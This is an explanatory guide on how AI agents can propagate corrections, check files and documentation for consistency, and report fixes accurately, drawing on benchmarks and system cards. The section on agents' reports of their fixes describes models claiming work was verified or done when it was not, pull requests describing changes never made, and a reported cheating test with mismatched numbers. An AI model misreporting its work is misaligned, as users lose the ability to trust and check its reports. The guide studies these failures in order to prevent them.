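A small repair can fix the immediate problem but leave its cause in place. Wang and colleagues tested their system with GPT-4o on 150 failed runs in shopping, travel and customer support. They checked whether the agent gave the right answer after the repair, then asked the same question in a fresh session with the repaired memory. The "right both times" column below combines their two published rates.

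| Method | Right after repair | Of those, wrong when asked again | Right both times | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun only the affected steps behind the answer | 85.3% | 26.6% | 63% | 5.7 |
| Let a model review the run and plan the repair | 77.3% | 12.1% | 68% | 9.8 |
| Rerun every step that can be rerun | 84.0% | 7.1% | 78% | 24.0 |

The most selective method ranks best if only the first answer is counted, but worst when the second is included. Most of its failures came from outdated memories that an earlier update or deletion should have removed. In those cases, 78.1% of the repaired answers were wrong again when the question was repeated.

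Doing more work helps only if the new results are right. *MemShift* separates noticing a change from repairing its effects with a simple formula:

share right after a change = (1 − m)r + ma

Here m is the share of changed items that the memory failed to invalidate, r is the share of re-derived items that were right, and a is the share of missed items that were right anyway. Some test items were values that depended on a user's own definition, such as "important contacts" for people the user had met often enough in recent weeks. After the user changed a definition, a memory that never detected the change had 7.5% of the affected values right. A memory that detected nearly every change and had the model Qwen3.5-9B re-derive the values had 6.7% right, while exact recalculation got all of them right.

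Four open-weight models re-derived at most 25% of these values correctly across three kinds of change, while exact recalculation got at least 91% right. Claude Sonnet 5.5, a stronger model, got 91.8% right when given every relevant record, but 50.0% when given only a selection. Reading every record took up to 44,357 tokens for a single value.

Having the model write a program for the calculation also improved accuracy and used fewer resources. After ordinary changes to the records, programs by Qwen3.5-9B raised accuracy on these values by 57.4 percentage points over its own re-derivations, compared with 82.9 points for exact recalculation. But after deletions, the programs often returned values for records that no longer existed, so an agent should check that a program's inputs still exist. Links to the records a value previously used can also miss new records that should now count. These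 links failed to flag 16.9% of changed items after revisions to the records and 32.4% after changes of definition.

Every edit by a model can also damage the rest of the file. Laban and colleagues measured this risk in DELEGATE-52, a benchmark covering 52 kinds of professional document, by asking models to make a change and then reverse it. One task was to split an accounting ledger into a file for each expense category, then merge the files back in date order. A model that made no errors would recover the original. The 25% loss mentioned earlier is the average for three models after ten such round trips. Gemini 3.1 Pro preserved 80.9% of the content, Claude Opus 4.6 73.1% and GPT-5.4 71.5%.

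About 80% of the damage came from occasional round trips that each lowered the score by at least 10 points. GPT-5.4 preserved 91.4% of documents of about 1,000 tokens but only 59.9% of those of about 10,000. When it was given basic tools for editing files, its overall score fell slightly, from 71.5% to 68.3%. Python code was the main exception, with 17 of the 19 models preserving it almost perfectly.

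Unnecessary edits add risk, as a rough calculation shows. GPT-5.4 caused one of the large losses on its first round trip in 13.9% of runs, or about 7% per edit. Suppose a corrected fact has eight dependents in separate files and, as in the supply-chain runs, a quarter of them are wrong. If the risks are independent, editing all eight files gives a 44% chance of at least one large loss, compared with 14% for editing only the two wrong ones. The true risk from a correction is probably much lower, because DELEGATE-52 tests demanding transformations, newer models may cause fewer losses, and changing one number is a small local edit. But the risk still grows with the number of files the agent rewrites.

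An agent can check many files and still edit only a few. When a program can calculate the derived values, the agent can recalculate all of them and overwrite only those that have changed. For prose, it can compare each statement with the corrected facts and edit only the statements that conflict with them.

In the California task, the agent would first confirm the new total against the raw records and hold back the slides. It would then update the workbook, recalculate the comparison with February, and update both stored copies of the chart's data. Next it would revise the written conclusions, because some of them depend on the comparison or the chart, and finally any summary of them. If the agent edited the summary first, it might have to guess what the recalculated figures would show.

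## Checking that files, data and documentation agree

After repairing the files that depend on a corrected source, an agent has to check that they now agree with it. A program can compare numbers exactly and gives the same result whoever runs it. Checking a comment against code, or a conclusion against the figures behind it, takes judgement and misses more errors. The agent should therefore run the mechanical checks first and use a model's judgement for whatever they don't cover.

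### Comparing values across formats

To compare a value across formats, a program has to extract it from each place, convert it to a common unit and allow for rounding. Suppose an agent has corrected California's January total in a JSON file (a text format for named values) but left the old figure in the written summary:

- JSON field: `"total_mwh": 20075477`
- Summary: "California's total was 20.7 million MWh in January."

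The check takes four steps:

1. Read 20,075,477 from the JSON field, and take the unit from the field's name.
2. Find the sentence about California's January total and read "20.7 million MWh" from it.
3. Convert the JSON value to millions, which gives 20.075477.
4. Round that to one decimal place, as in the sentence. The result is 20.1, not 20.7, so the sentence is stale.

Rounding the data to the precision used in the sentence works better than allowing a fixed tolerance. The two figures differ by about 3%, so a 5% tolerance would accept the stale one. Requiring an exact match would reject even the correct "20.1 million", much as Wu and Wu's grader rejected Codex's unrounded figure. For a statement such as "down 12% in February", the program has to calculate the percentage from the two months' totals before comparing.

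The program should read a slide chart's value from both its cache and its embedded workbook and compare each with the JSON value. It should also compare any metadata that repeats the figure, such as the chart's text description.

The check should fail if it can't find a value. If someone rewords the summary and the search pattern no longer matches, a program that skips missing values will report success without comparing anything, like the pyflow command that ran no tests.

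Mechanical checks of this kind can help an agent finish a correction. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, 2026) describes a repository of personal records that several agents edited daily. Some of its documents stated how many "skills" (instruction files for particular tasks) it contained. In a test, Claude Sonnet 5.5 added a skill in three runs and left one or two of these counts out of date each time. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi then added a program that compared each stated count with the files on disk and printed the lines that were wrong. With the program in place, the agent corrected every count in two runs and declined the task in a third for an unrelated reason. Five completed runs are too few to establish the effect, and the program could detect only wrong counts. Each time Hassanzadeh Aliabadi added a check for one kind of outdated statement, a different kind appeared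 within nine days.

### Why agreement is not enough

Comparing copies can't detect an error they all share, so at least one comparison has to use something the agent did not derive from the figure being tested, such as a total recalculated from California's raw records.

The recalculation should also be independent of the original one. If the agent's script left out a power plant, rerunning it would produce the same wrong total. A short new calculation that also counts the records would have a better chance of exposing the mistake. If the raw records were wrong, neither calculation would reveal it, and the agent would need evidence from outside the project.

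### Early checks of comments against code

Comments and other documentation are harder to check because they seldom contain a value that a program can extract. Early tools therefore looked for a few patterns, according to *DocPrism* (Xu, Wahab and colleagues, 2026). In 2007, iComment searched comments in C code for words such as "must" and "should", then checked whether the code followed the stated rules about locks and function calls. It had a precision of 0.61. In 2012, @tComment inferred from Java comments whether an input could be empty ("null"), then ran the code to test this. It had a precision of 0.48.

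Later researchers trained models to detect any kind of mismatch. *Deep Just-In-Time Inconsistency Detection Between Comments and Source Code* (2020), by Panthaplackel and colleagues, distinguishes post hoc checks, which use only the current code and comment, from just-in-time checks, which also use the latest code change and run before the programmer saves it to the project's history. The just-in-time model did better. Just-in-time checking suits an agent that has just made a fix, since the agent can supply the lines it changed.

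However, the training data, 40,688 examples from 1,518 Java projects, had a serious flaw. The old comment was labeled inconsistent with the new code if developers had changed the function and its comment together, and consistent if they had changed only the function. A comment that a developer had forgotten to update was therefore labeled consistent, so a model could learn to accept the errors it was supposed to find. When people checked a sample, 8% to 12% of the "consistent" labels and 26% to 28% of the "inconsistent" ones were wrong.

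Good results on this data did not carry over to real projects. Other researchers had tuned a model, C4RLLaMA, on the data. When Xu and colleagues checked its output by hand, its precision was 0.83 on a sample of the same data. When given 500 Java functions with their real documentation, it flagged all 500, and its precision was 0.08 in the sample they checked.

### Running the code

Some recent tools run the code instead of only reading it. Kiecker, Sparka and colleagues (2026), in *CASCADE*, turn a function's documentation into tests. Their main example is `startsWithAny`, a function in the Java library Apache Commons Lang that checks how a piece of text begins. Its documentation stated that capital and small letters made no difference, but in the code they did. CASCADE checks a function like this in four steps:

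1. A language model writes tests from the documentation. One of them expects "HELLO world!" to count as starting with "hello".
2. CASCADE runs the tests on the existing code. If they all pass, it reports nothing. In this case, one fails.
3. The test itself could be wrong, so the model writes a new version of the function from the documentation, without seeing the old one. CASCADE runs the same tests on the new version.
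4. CASCADE reports an inconsistency only if a test that failed on the old code passes on the new code, and no test that passed on the old code now fails.

Kiecker and colleagues tested CASCADE on 71 Java functions whose documentation the developers had later corrected, and on the 71 corrected versions. CASCADE found 15 of the inconsistencies and raised two false alarms, for a precision of 0.88 and a recall of 0.21. If it had reported every function that failed a test in step 2, it would have found 41 inconsistencies but raised 27 false alarms. Most misses occurred because the tests did not compile or did not exercise the faulty behaviour. In both false alarms, the documentation was vague, and the model had made the same wrong assumption in the test and in the new code.

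The researchers also used CASCADE on current open-source projects, mostly with an older model. In the nine projects where it found real inconsistencies, it produced 30 correct reports and 44 false alarms. The researchers submitted 13 of the 30 correct reports and judged the rest too minor; 10 of the 13 have since led to fixes. Sometimes the code was wrong rather than the documentation. In Bogus, a C# library that generates test data, a function for random numbers crashed on some of the large values that its documentation allowed. An agent that automatically rewrote the documentation to match the code would have documented this bug as intended behavior.

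*METAMON* (Lee, An and Yoo, 2025) compares the code's behaviour with its documentation. EvoSuite, a test generator, writes tests that record what a function currently returns, and a language model judges whether the recorded result fits the documentation. For example, the researchers planted a fault in a function that should return the package name "line" for the input "line.separator". The generated test recorded "ine" as the expected result, which conflicts with the documentation. The model judges each test five times and a reversed version (that the result is *not* "ine") five times. METAMON combines the ten answers into a score from −1 to 1 and flags a mismatch if the score is −0.1 or lower. Without the reversed version, its flags were no better than guessing.

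On 9,482 pairs of tests and documentation, METAMON's precision was 0.72 and its recall 0.48. For 100 real inconsistencies, this means:

- found: 100 × 0.48 = 48
- missed: 100 − 48 = 52
- flagged in total: 48 / 0.72 ≈ 67
- false alarms: 67 − 48 = 19

Half of the pairs in the test were inconsistent, so the count of 19 false alarms is based on 100 consistent pairs alongside the 100 inconsistent ones. A project with more consistent functions for every inconsistent one would produce more false alarms. The next table repeats the calculation for a project where one function in ten is inconsistent. Kiecker and colleagues measured a precision of 0.39 for CASCADE at that ratio. The figure for METAMON assumes that it flags the same share of consistent pairs as before.

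| For 100 real inconsistencies | Found | Missed | False alarms among 100 consistent functions | False alarms among 900 consistent functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CASCADE | 21 | 79 | 3 | 33 |
| METAMON | 48 | 52 | 19 | about 170 |

An agent that has just made a correction needs to check only the functions that depend on what it corrected. A larger share of these are likely to be wrong than in the project as a whole, so the number of false alarms would probably fall between the values in the last two columns.

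The results in the table are not directly comparable between the tools because the test sets differ. CASCADE was tested on inconsistencies that developers had corrected, while METAMON was tested on inconsistencies created from artificial faults, which Kiecker and colleagues consider unrealistic. METAMON also used GPT-3.5, a very old model. Lee and colleagues examined 21 inconsistencies that METAMON had classified as consistent with high confidence. In 16 of them, the cause was faulty reasoning, such as treating one half as smaller than one third, so a current model would probably do better. METAMON missed the other five because the documentation was too vague or the model lacked context.

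METAMON was tested only on functions whose documentation describes both the inputs and the return value. It also excludes tests that expect an error, so it would miss outdated documentation about when a function fails. A stricter threshold of −0.4 raises its precision to 0.93 but lowers its recall to 0.20, which is close to CASCADE's results on a balanced set.

### Reading the code

DocPrism gives a language model one function and that function's own documentation, without running any code. When Xu and colleagues simply asked models to find inconsistencies, the models flagged over 90% of functions, often because the documentation left out some detail of the code. Telling the models to ignore such omissions barely reduced the number flagged.

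DocPrism instead has the model fill in a form that separates three kinds of difference between code and documentation. In an "over-promise", the documentation describes something the code doesn't do. In a "direct mismatch", the two conflict, as in a function from the Hoppscotch project that should have returned the highest index plus 1 but did not add the 1. In an "under-promise", the code does something the documentation leaves out. A separate program then discards the under-promises.

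On 52 Python functions, this cut the share flagged from 98% to 14% and raised the F1 from 0.22 to 0.77. The 98% and the 0.22 come from different prompts, but the prompt with an F1 of 0.22 still flagged 94% of the functions. The published rates imply that only six of the 52 functions were inconsistent, and that DocPrism found five of them with two false alarms. The paper gives its recall as 0.71, but the F1 and accuracy fit five out of six, or 0.83. If DocPrism had missed one more, the F1 would have been 0.67.

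A larger test covered 1,991 functions from 20 popular projects in four programming languages. DocPrism flagged 17% of them, and 63% of the flagged functions were confirmed as inconsistent, which is 11% of all the functions. The researchers didn't check the functions it hadn't flagged, so its recall on real projects is unknown. Nearly half of the false reports came from faulty reasoning, and about a third happened because the model couldn't see another function that the code called.

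DocPrism is designed to ignore behaviour that the documentation doesn't mention. If an agent changes a flight report so that cancelled flights no longer count as late, and the documentation never mentioned cancelled flights, DocPrism should report nothing. CASCADE can sometimes catch such an omission. In RustQuant, a finance library, it found a function that set a value but returned the change in that value instead of the new value, which the documentation didn't mention.

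All three tools compare a function with its own documentation, so they would miss a stale statement in a project's introduction, a tutorial or another function's comment. *DocSync* (2026), which presents an agent for repairing documentation, calls outdated code examples in such guides "tutorial rot". The tools also don't check against the correction itself, so all three could pass a function and comment that agree on the old 10-minute threshold for late flights. The agent has to compare the function, its comment and the project's tests with the new definition, because the tests can be out of date too.

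### Figures and whole documents

Many leftover errors are in reports, charts and notes, where there is no code to run. An agent can ask a model to look for contradictions, but the result depends heavily on how specific the request is. In *When Figures Disagree with Text*, Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) gave six models 31 complete research papers to review. In each paper, a human reviewer had documented a contradiction between the text and a figure or table. Of the 1,445 reviews the models produced, 60.6% mentioned the faulty figure or table, but only 3.3% identified the contradiction.

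In a separate run, naming the figure without saying that anything was wrong with it raised the success rate from 4.3% to 20.4%. A general instruction to check for contradictions did not help. Having the model choose which figures to check did not help either. It gave a rate of 4.8%, partly because the model's three top choices included the faulty figure only 34% of the time. Two language models decided which reviews counted as successes, and they were lenient. Human readers confirmed only 10 of a sample of 19 reviews that the models had accepted. The true rates are therefore probably lower, but the comparison suggests that a checker needs a list of specific places to compare, which an agent that has just propagated a correction already has.

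A general search for stale statements finds more in plain text files. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi tested a monthly check of this kind on 47 real stale statements in the personal repository. One run with Claude Sonnet 5.5 found about half of them, and three runs together found 30. Nine runs across three models all missed the same 12. False alarms were rare, with a precision of at least 0.93 in every run. The measured recall is probably too high, because a language model had already found 22 of the 47 in an earlier check.

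The model checks were best at finding direct contradictions. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi planted 20 errors, and the model found wrong schedules every time and wrong counts in 72% of cases. It found wrong descriptions of what a script did, and a wrong deadline, in only a third of cases. An agent would need the model most for these errors, because a program can compare schedules and counts.

### Who should run the check

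A mechanical comparison gives the same result whether or not the agent that made the fix runs it, provided that the agent doesn't take the expected values from its own corrected files. If a check requires judgement, that agent may overlook its own misreading for the same reason it made the mistake.

One simple remedy is to review the work in a new session, where the model sees it without the conversation that produced it. *Cross-Context Review* (2026), an early report by Tae-Eun Song, found that this improved reviews. The advantage shrank in Song's later analysis, *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), which excluded one set of reviews because their origin was uncertain. The reviewers looked for 150 errors planted in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts. The average F1 was 28.6% for a new session and 27.1% for the original one, which is not a significant difference. A second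 review in the original session scored 21.7%, significantly worse than a new session.

One new-session review by Claude Opus 4.6, which had written the material, plus one by GPT-5.4 found 57% of the planted errors, while two by Claude found 43%. The mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer rather than from mixing models. Other models did better than Claude on the tutorials, and Claude did better on its own code, but Song did not test whether these differences were significant. A program matched the reviewers' findings to the planted errors, and nobody checked its matches by hand.

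Other research also supports using a different model as the checker. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that models gained most when a model from another family checked their answers, and very little from checking their own. Strong models were more likely to accept a wrong answer if it came from themselves or a related model. But AI reviewers aren't always more lenient with their own work. In *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026), three of four review products left 58% to 65% more comments on changes written by the same product than on changes by others, and the fourth showed almost no difference. These counts don't measure whether the comments were correct.

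A second model can also damage the work by editing it. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 review each other's solutions to 116 programming problems and write the final versions without running them.

| Writer | No review | Reviewed by Claude | Reviewed by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 91.4% correct | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% correct | 89.7% | 84.5% |

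When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's programs, it fixed 3 and broke 13. The model that wrote better programs was also better at reviewing them, so having a different model review the work doesn't make up for that model being less capable.

Even a capable reviewer misses many errors. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) tested AI agents on 1,800 code reviews. The top five comments from the best agent, which used Claude Opus 5, caught 79.6% of the bugs that people had found before merging a change, but only 64.2% of those that people had found later. Errors that human reviewers miss are apparently harder for AI reviewers to catch too.

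None of these experiments began with an agent that had just corrected its own error, so they are only indirect evidence about who should check such a correction. A cautious approach is for the agent that made the fix to run the mechanical checks, then give a capable model in a new session the corrected facts and the list of places to compare. The reviewer should also search for places the first agent may have missed, and report problems without editing the files. The first agent can then confirm each problem against the source, fix it and rerun the mechanical checks.

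## Checking the agent's own report of the fix

After correcting an error, the agent usually describes the fix in a closing message, a commit message or a pull request description. That description is also a derived artifact, and its source is the changes the agent made. It needs more care than any other derived artifact because it is often the only thing a person reads. If the agent in the California task corrects only the workbook but writes "Fixed the January total everywhere", the analyst has no reason to check the slides.

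If an agent reports a change it never made, anyone can disprove the claim from the diff, the line-by-line record of what changed. A claim that nothing else needed changing is harder to test, because the diff does not show places the agent missed.

### How often descriptions and code disagree

Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, examined 23,247 pull requests that five coding agents had submitted to popular open-source projects. They scored how well each title and description fitted the code:

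score = 0.3 × scope + 0.4 × file types + 0.3 × task type

"Scope" is whether the description's length suits the amount of code changed. "File types" is whether the kinds of file the description mentions, such as tests, are among those changed. "Task type" is whether the description's wording suits the kind of job, such as a bug fix. A score below 0.61 counted as a strong mismatch.

If each part runs from 0 to 1, a description that claims new tests when no test file changed can score at most 0.3 + 0 + 0.3 = 0.6, just below the threshold. A description that fails only on scope can still score 0.7 and pass. An agent that changed one configuration file out of five and wrote "corrected the timeout in every configuration file" could get a perfect score, because the job, the file type and the length would all fit. The study therefore provides little evidence about false claims of completeness.

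| Agent | Pull requests | Strong mismatch | Accepted, with strong mismatch | Accepted, all others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | 2,675 | 234 (8.7%) | 3.4% | 59.4% |
| Cursor | 682 | 31 (4.5%) | 67.7% | 73.3% |
| Claude Code | 220 | 2 (0.9%) | 50.0% | 69.3% |
| OpenAI Codex | 16,779 | 128 (0.8%) | 62.5% | 87.2% |
| Devin | 2,891 | 11 (0.4%) | 45.5% | 58.3% |
| All | 23,247 | 406 (1.7%) | 28.3% | 80.0% |

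The 1.7% is probably too low. The score had a precision of 0.74 and a recall of 0.55 on 600 pull requests that two of the researchers labelled by hand. If those rates held for the whole collection, about 550 pull requests (2.4%) would have a strong mismatch. That estimate is rough, because the researchers picked the 600 to cover the range of scores rather than at random. They also counted partial mismatches as matches.

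The researchers sorted 432 pull requests with partial or strong mismatches by hand. In 45.4% of them, the agent described changes it had not made. Another 22.0% left out significant changes, and 18.8% had placeholder text or were unfinished. Among the bug fixes, 53.5% had descriptions of changes that were never made. Bug fixes are the closest category to corrections, but the study doesn't separate an agent's fixes of its own errors from fixes of other people's.

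Projects accepted 28.3% of the pull requests with a strong mismatch and 80.0% of the rest, a gap of 51.7 percentage points. The paper calls this "51.7% lower", but strictly that would mean an acceptance rate of about 39%. Much of the gap comes from GitHub Copilot, which produced 234 of the 406 mismatched pull requests. Projects accepted only 8 of those 234. Without Copilot, the published figures give acceptance rates of about 62% and 83%, a gap of about 20 points.

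The study is observational, so it can't show that bad descriptions caused the rejections. The association remained after Gong and colleagues controlled for the agent, the type of task and the size of the change, but they did not control for whether the work was finished. If an agent opened a pull request, described its plan and never wrote the code, the description would not match the code, and the project would reject the request however it was described. This may explain many of the Copilot cases, since 74% of Copilot's classified mismatches were descriptions of changes that had not been made.

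Accepted pull requests with a strong mismatch took 55.8 hours to merge on average, compared with 16.0 for the others. The researchers call the difference about 40 hours of waste per pull request. But pull requests with a mismatch received fewer reviews and comments on average, so the extra hours may have been mostly waiting.

### Why other studies found good agreement

Two studies of pull requests in the AIDev dataset found that agents describe their changes about as well as people do. In *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code*, Ogenrwot and Businge (2026) compared the wording and meaning of descriptions with the diffs in 24,014 merged pull requests by agents and 5,081 by people. Agents averaged slightly higher on all four measures. On one measure of meaning, the average was 0.83 for agents and 0.78 for people.

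In *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment*, Pham and Ghaleb (2026) assessed commit messages and pull request descriptions separately. For commit messages, they had a model write a message for each change from the code alone, then measured how similar the real message was to it. The median similarity was 0.72 for agents and 0.68 for people. For pull requests, they compared the description with the commit messages, not the code, and agents scored 0.86 and people 0.88. An agent that wrote "fixed everywhere" in both the description and the commit messages could therefore score well even if the fix was incomplete.

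These results are compatible with the 1.7%, because a small share of very bad descriptions barely changes an average or a median. Ogenrwot and Businge also left out unmerged pull requests, which accounted for 291 of the 406 strong mismatches that Gong and colleagues found.

Similarity is a poor test of truth. "Corrected the total in all three files" and "corrected the total in one of three files" share nearly all their words and most of their meaning. When Gong and colleagues used a general-purpose similarity model as a detector, it flagged 60% of all pull requests, and only 8% of its flags in the labelled sample were correct. Pham and Ghaleb acknowledge that their scores may not fully capture factual correctness.

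The agents in these studies are also old. The agent pull requests that Pham and Ghaleb collected date from December 2024 to July 2025.

### Work reported as verified when it was not

More recent evidence comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, a report published in June on the company's tests of the models. It includes a review of 886 cases in which Anthropic staff used a nearly final version for everyday tasks. In 16 of them (1.8%), the model reported work as done or verified when it wasn't. In another 41, it stated an unverified guess as fact. Claude searched the transcripts for these mistakes, so the count probably misses false claims that left no trace in a transcript.

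In one of the 16, a user asked the model to rebuild a revenue report. The model checked the structure and data types of the new workflow and simulated its permissions, but never ran it. It then told the user the work was "verified end-to-end". The user immediately ran the workflow, and it failed. The model's checks were real, but if it had listed them accurately, the user would have seen that the most important one, running the workflow, was missing.

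In a case from a different group, a model was looking for bugs in a new system for storing credentials. It wrote that two stored credentials with the same name could collide, so that one customer's requests might use another's credentials. It had opened a session to test this but had done nothing in it. When the user asked for proof, the model checked the session and found no activity.

In one case, the model was monitoring a software release and reported "no error signal at all" after searching for only one type of error. Meanwhile, 77,000 errors of another type had accumulated under different names. After someone identified the incident, the model first estimated its size at 37,000 to 54,000 requests, but the true number was about a million. It later added a third type of error to the incident because another agent said it belonged there. When the user questioned this, the model found that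 the alert for that error had gone off about three and a half minutes before the release. Even after the model admitted that its first report was wrong, its corrected reports contained errors, and it acknowledged that the user's doubts had exposed a real mistake three times.

Anthropic also tested reporting directly by giving models the record of a coding job that had gone wrong, for example with failing tests or a missing feature, and asking for a status report or a pull request description. Some requests praised the work first. Earlier Claude models failed to mention the problems more than half the time. Mythos 5 did much better than most of them, though slightly worse than Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic deliberately made the test hard by choosing jobs in which the original model had misled the user. The models being tested had not done the work themselves.

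### Changes since June

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) reports some improvement. In about 4,100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5.1 falsely claimed to have completed a task less often than earlier models did. Anthropic also searched training runs for final reports that clearly contradicted what the model had done. On a shared set of training tasks, it found them in 0.59% of runs by Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.18% of runs by Mythos 5.1. Rates for other recent models ranged from 0.16% to 0.30%, so most of the improvement came before Mythos 5.1. The true rates are higher because the detector flags only clear-cut cases.

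The same document reports that in the company's own work, the model still often "exaggerates the completeness of its work" and fails to verify important claims. In coding tasks where the answer was already somewhere in the files, Mythos 5.1 used it without telling the user 70.1% of the time, so its report may omit where a fix came from even if every sentence in it is true.

The next models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, appeared on November 9. Testers found that they communicate more clearly than their predecessors (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026), but clearer reports are not necessarily more accurate. Two days later, peralice gave Fable 5.2 tasks that tempt models to cheat, in a test peralice calls tentative (*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, 2026). An automatic grader marked some of the runs as cheating. After skimming what Fable had written about them,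 peralice concluded that the grader was faulty. A closer look showed that the numbers Fable gave for its solutions differed from those in its code, and that the difference mattered. Because the tasks invited cheating, the result doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary work, but it shows that a plausible report can mislead even a reader who is looking for misconduct.

### What a good correction report contains

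A trustworthy report lists every place the agent searched, every place it changed and every place it deliberately left alone, and it names what the agent did not check. None of the studies above tested such a report, but each of these steps addresses a failure that they found:

1. Before the first edit, save a copy of the files or note the current commit.
2. After the last edit, have a program compare the files with the saved version and list every file that the agent added, changed or deleted. The program has to unpack Word, Excel and PowerPoint files before comparing them. Take actions outside the files, such as sent messages, from the log of the agent's tool calls.
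3. Mark each item on the list of dependents as changed, deliberately left or not checked. Give a reason for each item left alone.
4. Compare these entries with the program's list. If the report claims a change that isn't on the list, the agent has to make the change or remove the claim. If a changed file is missing from the report, the agent has to explain the edit or undo it.
5. State which folders the agent searched and for what, including any files it could not open.
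6. For each check, give its result and say what it covered. "The type check passed; I did not run the workflow" is more useful than "verified".
7. Write the opening summary last, and claim no more than the list supports. If the agent edits anything afterwards, repeat the comparison and update the report.

For the California correction, the list might look like this:

| Place | Outcome | Reason or evidence |
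|---|---|---|
| Total in the review workbook | Changed | 20,705,477 to 20,075,477, recalculated from the raw records |
| Chart in the slides | Changed | Both the cache and the embedded workbook now match the new total |
| "About 20.7 million" in the conclusions | Changed | Now "about 20.1 million" |
| "Above 20 million" in the conclusions | Left | Still true |
| Raw records | Left | Already correct |
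| Older slides in the archive folder | Not checked | The file needs a password |

The summary above the table could then read: "I corrected the January total in the workbook, slides and conclusions. An older set of slides may still have the wrong figure." The warning belongs in the summary because many people will not read the table.

Two reports in the June system card show why it helps for an agent to report what it left unchanged. Both models worked with an existing script that treated missing ages as zero, and nobody had told them about the flaw. While adding a median to the results, Opus 4.8 also fixed the mean so that both figures would treat missing ages the same way. It told the user that this went beyond the request and explained how to undo it. Mythos 5 kept the zeros. It reported that 2 of the 42 records had no age, that this lowered both figures, and that a one-line change would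 fix it. Judging by the published numbers, the mean should have been 37.0 instead of 35.24. Anthropic preferred the first report, partly because Mythos 5 had called the flaw a "convention". But both reports gave the user enough information to disagree with the model's decision.

A program can compare the reported changes with the diff, but it can't judge whether the agent was right to leave an item unchanged. A reviewer should open a few of the items the agent left alone and search for at least one form of the old value that the agent did not list. For a reviewer with less time, Gong and colleagues recommend checking that the diff is not empty, that the description isn't too short for the amount of code changed, and that it contains no leftover placeholder such as "[WIP]" (work in progress).

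## Preventing disagreement between copies

Keeping fewer copies of a fact gives an agent fewer places to correct, and automatically marking the other copies as out of date when the fact changes makes the agent less likely to miss one. Engineers who run computer systems have long used both methods against configuration drift.

### Configuration drift

Many teams describe the servers and databases they want in text files, and a program sets up the real ones to match. According to Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS (2025), drift, a mismatch between the files and the real system, occurs when someone changes the system without going through the files, often while troubleshooting an incident.

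Suppose a website fails and an engineer raises a server's memory limit by hand from 1 GB to 2 GB. The site recovers, but the configuration file still sets the limit to 1 GB, so the next deployment may bring back the old limit and the failure. The correction is incomplete because the engineer didn't update the source. An agent makes the same mistake if it corrects a figure in a finished web page but not in the file that generates the page.

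Operations teams handle drift by repeatedly comparing the declared state with the actual one. In Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many machines, small programs called controllers do this. Kubernetes' *Controllers* compares them to a thermostat, which turns the heating on or off to bring a room closer to the temperature someone has set. A controller works in a loop:

1. It reads the desired state from a field called `spec`, for example that a certain task should run to completion.
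2. It reads the current state.
3. If the two differ, it makes or requests a change that brings the current state closer to the desired one, such as starting a program that does the task.
4. It reports the new state, then starts again.

The loop never ends, because the system can change at any moment.

Terraform, a tool from HashiCorp, lets a person review proposed changes to a system before it makes them. HashiCorp's *terraform plan command* explains that `terraform plan` reads the current state of the real system, compares the configuration files with it, and proposes changes that would make the system match the files, without carrying them out. A second command, `terraform apply`, carries out the changes after somebody approves them. HashiCorp advises checking the final plan just before applying it, since the system may have changed after an earlier preview.

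A difference between the two states doesn't show which one is right. In HashiCorp's *Run a refresh-only operation*, someone renames a server by hand, Terraform detects the new name, and the user has to choose between accepting it into the configuration and restoring the old one. *Using drift-aware change sets* describes how CloudFormation, AWS's equivalent of Terraform, can help with this choice by comparing three states. For the website, it would show 2 GB on the server, 1 GB in the last deployment and 1 GB in the new template, so the engineer could see that deploying would undo the emergency fix. Comparing only the two templates would show no change.

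Accepting the actual state automatically is risky too. In HashiCorp's *Use refresh-only mode to sync Terraform state*, a user sets the wrong region, so Terraform looks for a server in the wrong place and proposes deleting the server's entry from its records. An older command, which HashiCorp now discourages, would have deleted the entry without confirmation.

### What carries over to an agent's files

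An agent can follow the same order of work: read the files' current contents, compare them with the source, propose edits, make them after any review, and compare again. It should not rely on memory for the first step. *Remediation* describes a session in which Google's Gemini CLI ran a command to create a folder, carried on as if the folder existed when the command had failed, and destroyed the user's files by trying to move them there.

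Notes also go out of date. *What My Checks Missed After an AI Agent Deleted 474 Files* (2026) describes a project that had been idle for about a month, whose notes listed 14 code repositories that still needed converting. A two-minute recount showed that some of the 14 had nothing left to convert, and that the list was missing repositories created after it was written.

The comparison works well for named values such as JSON fields, worksheet cells and version numbers, but it can still give misleading or incomplete results. AWS's *Detect unmanaged configuration changes to stacks and resources with drift detection* warns that CloudFormation reports drift if one side has "1024 MB" and the other "1GB". CloudFormation checks only values that someone set explicitly, and it cannot compare passwords because the services that store them never return them. It also reports a group of resources as "in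 sync" when it cannot check any of them.

A program cannot check prose against a declared state, because no file specifies what a sentence such as "January demand was unusually high" should say. A person or a model has to reread the sentence to check it. Having a model continuously rewrite prose would be unwise, since each rewrite could damage the document.

### Storing a fact once and generating the rest

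The most direct way to prevent disagreement is to store a fact in one file and have every other place refer to it. In Quarto, a system that builds reports and websites from text files, an author can save a value in a file called `_variables.yml` and insert it by name. Quarto's *Variables* recommends this instead of repeating a value such as a version number. Authors can share whole passages in the same way, but shared text usually has to be general enough to fit everywhere it appears, according to Henry (2024) in *Use meta + include to customize reusable content*.

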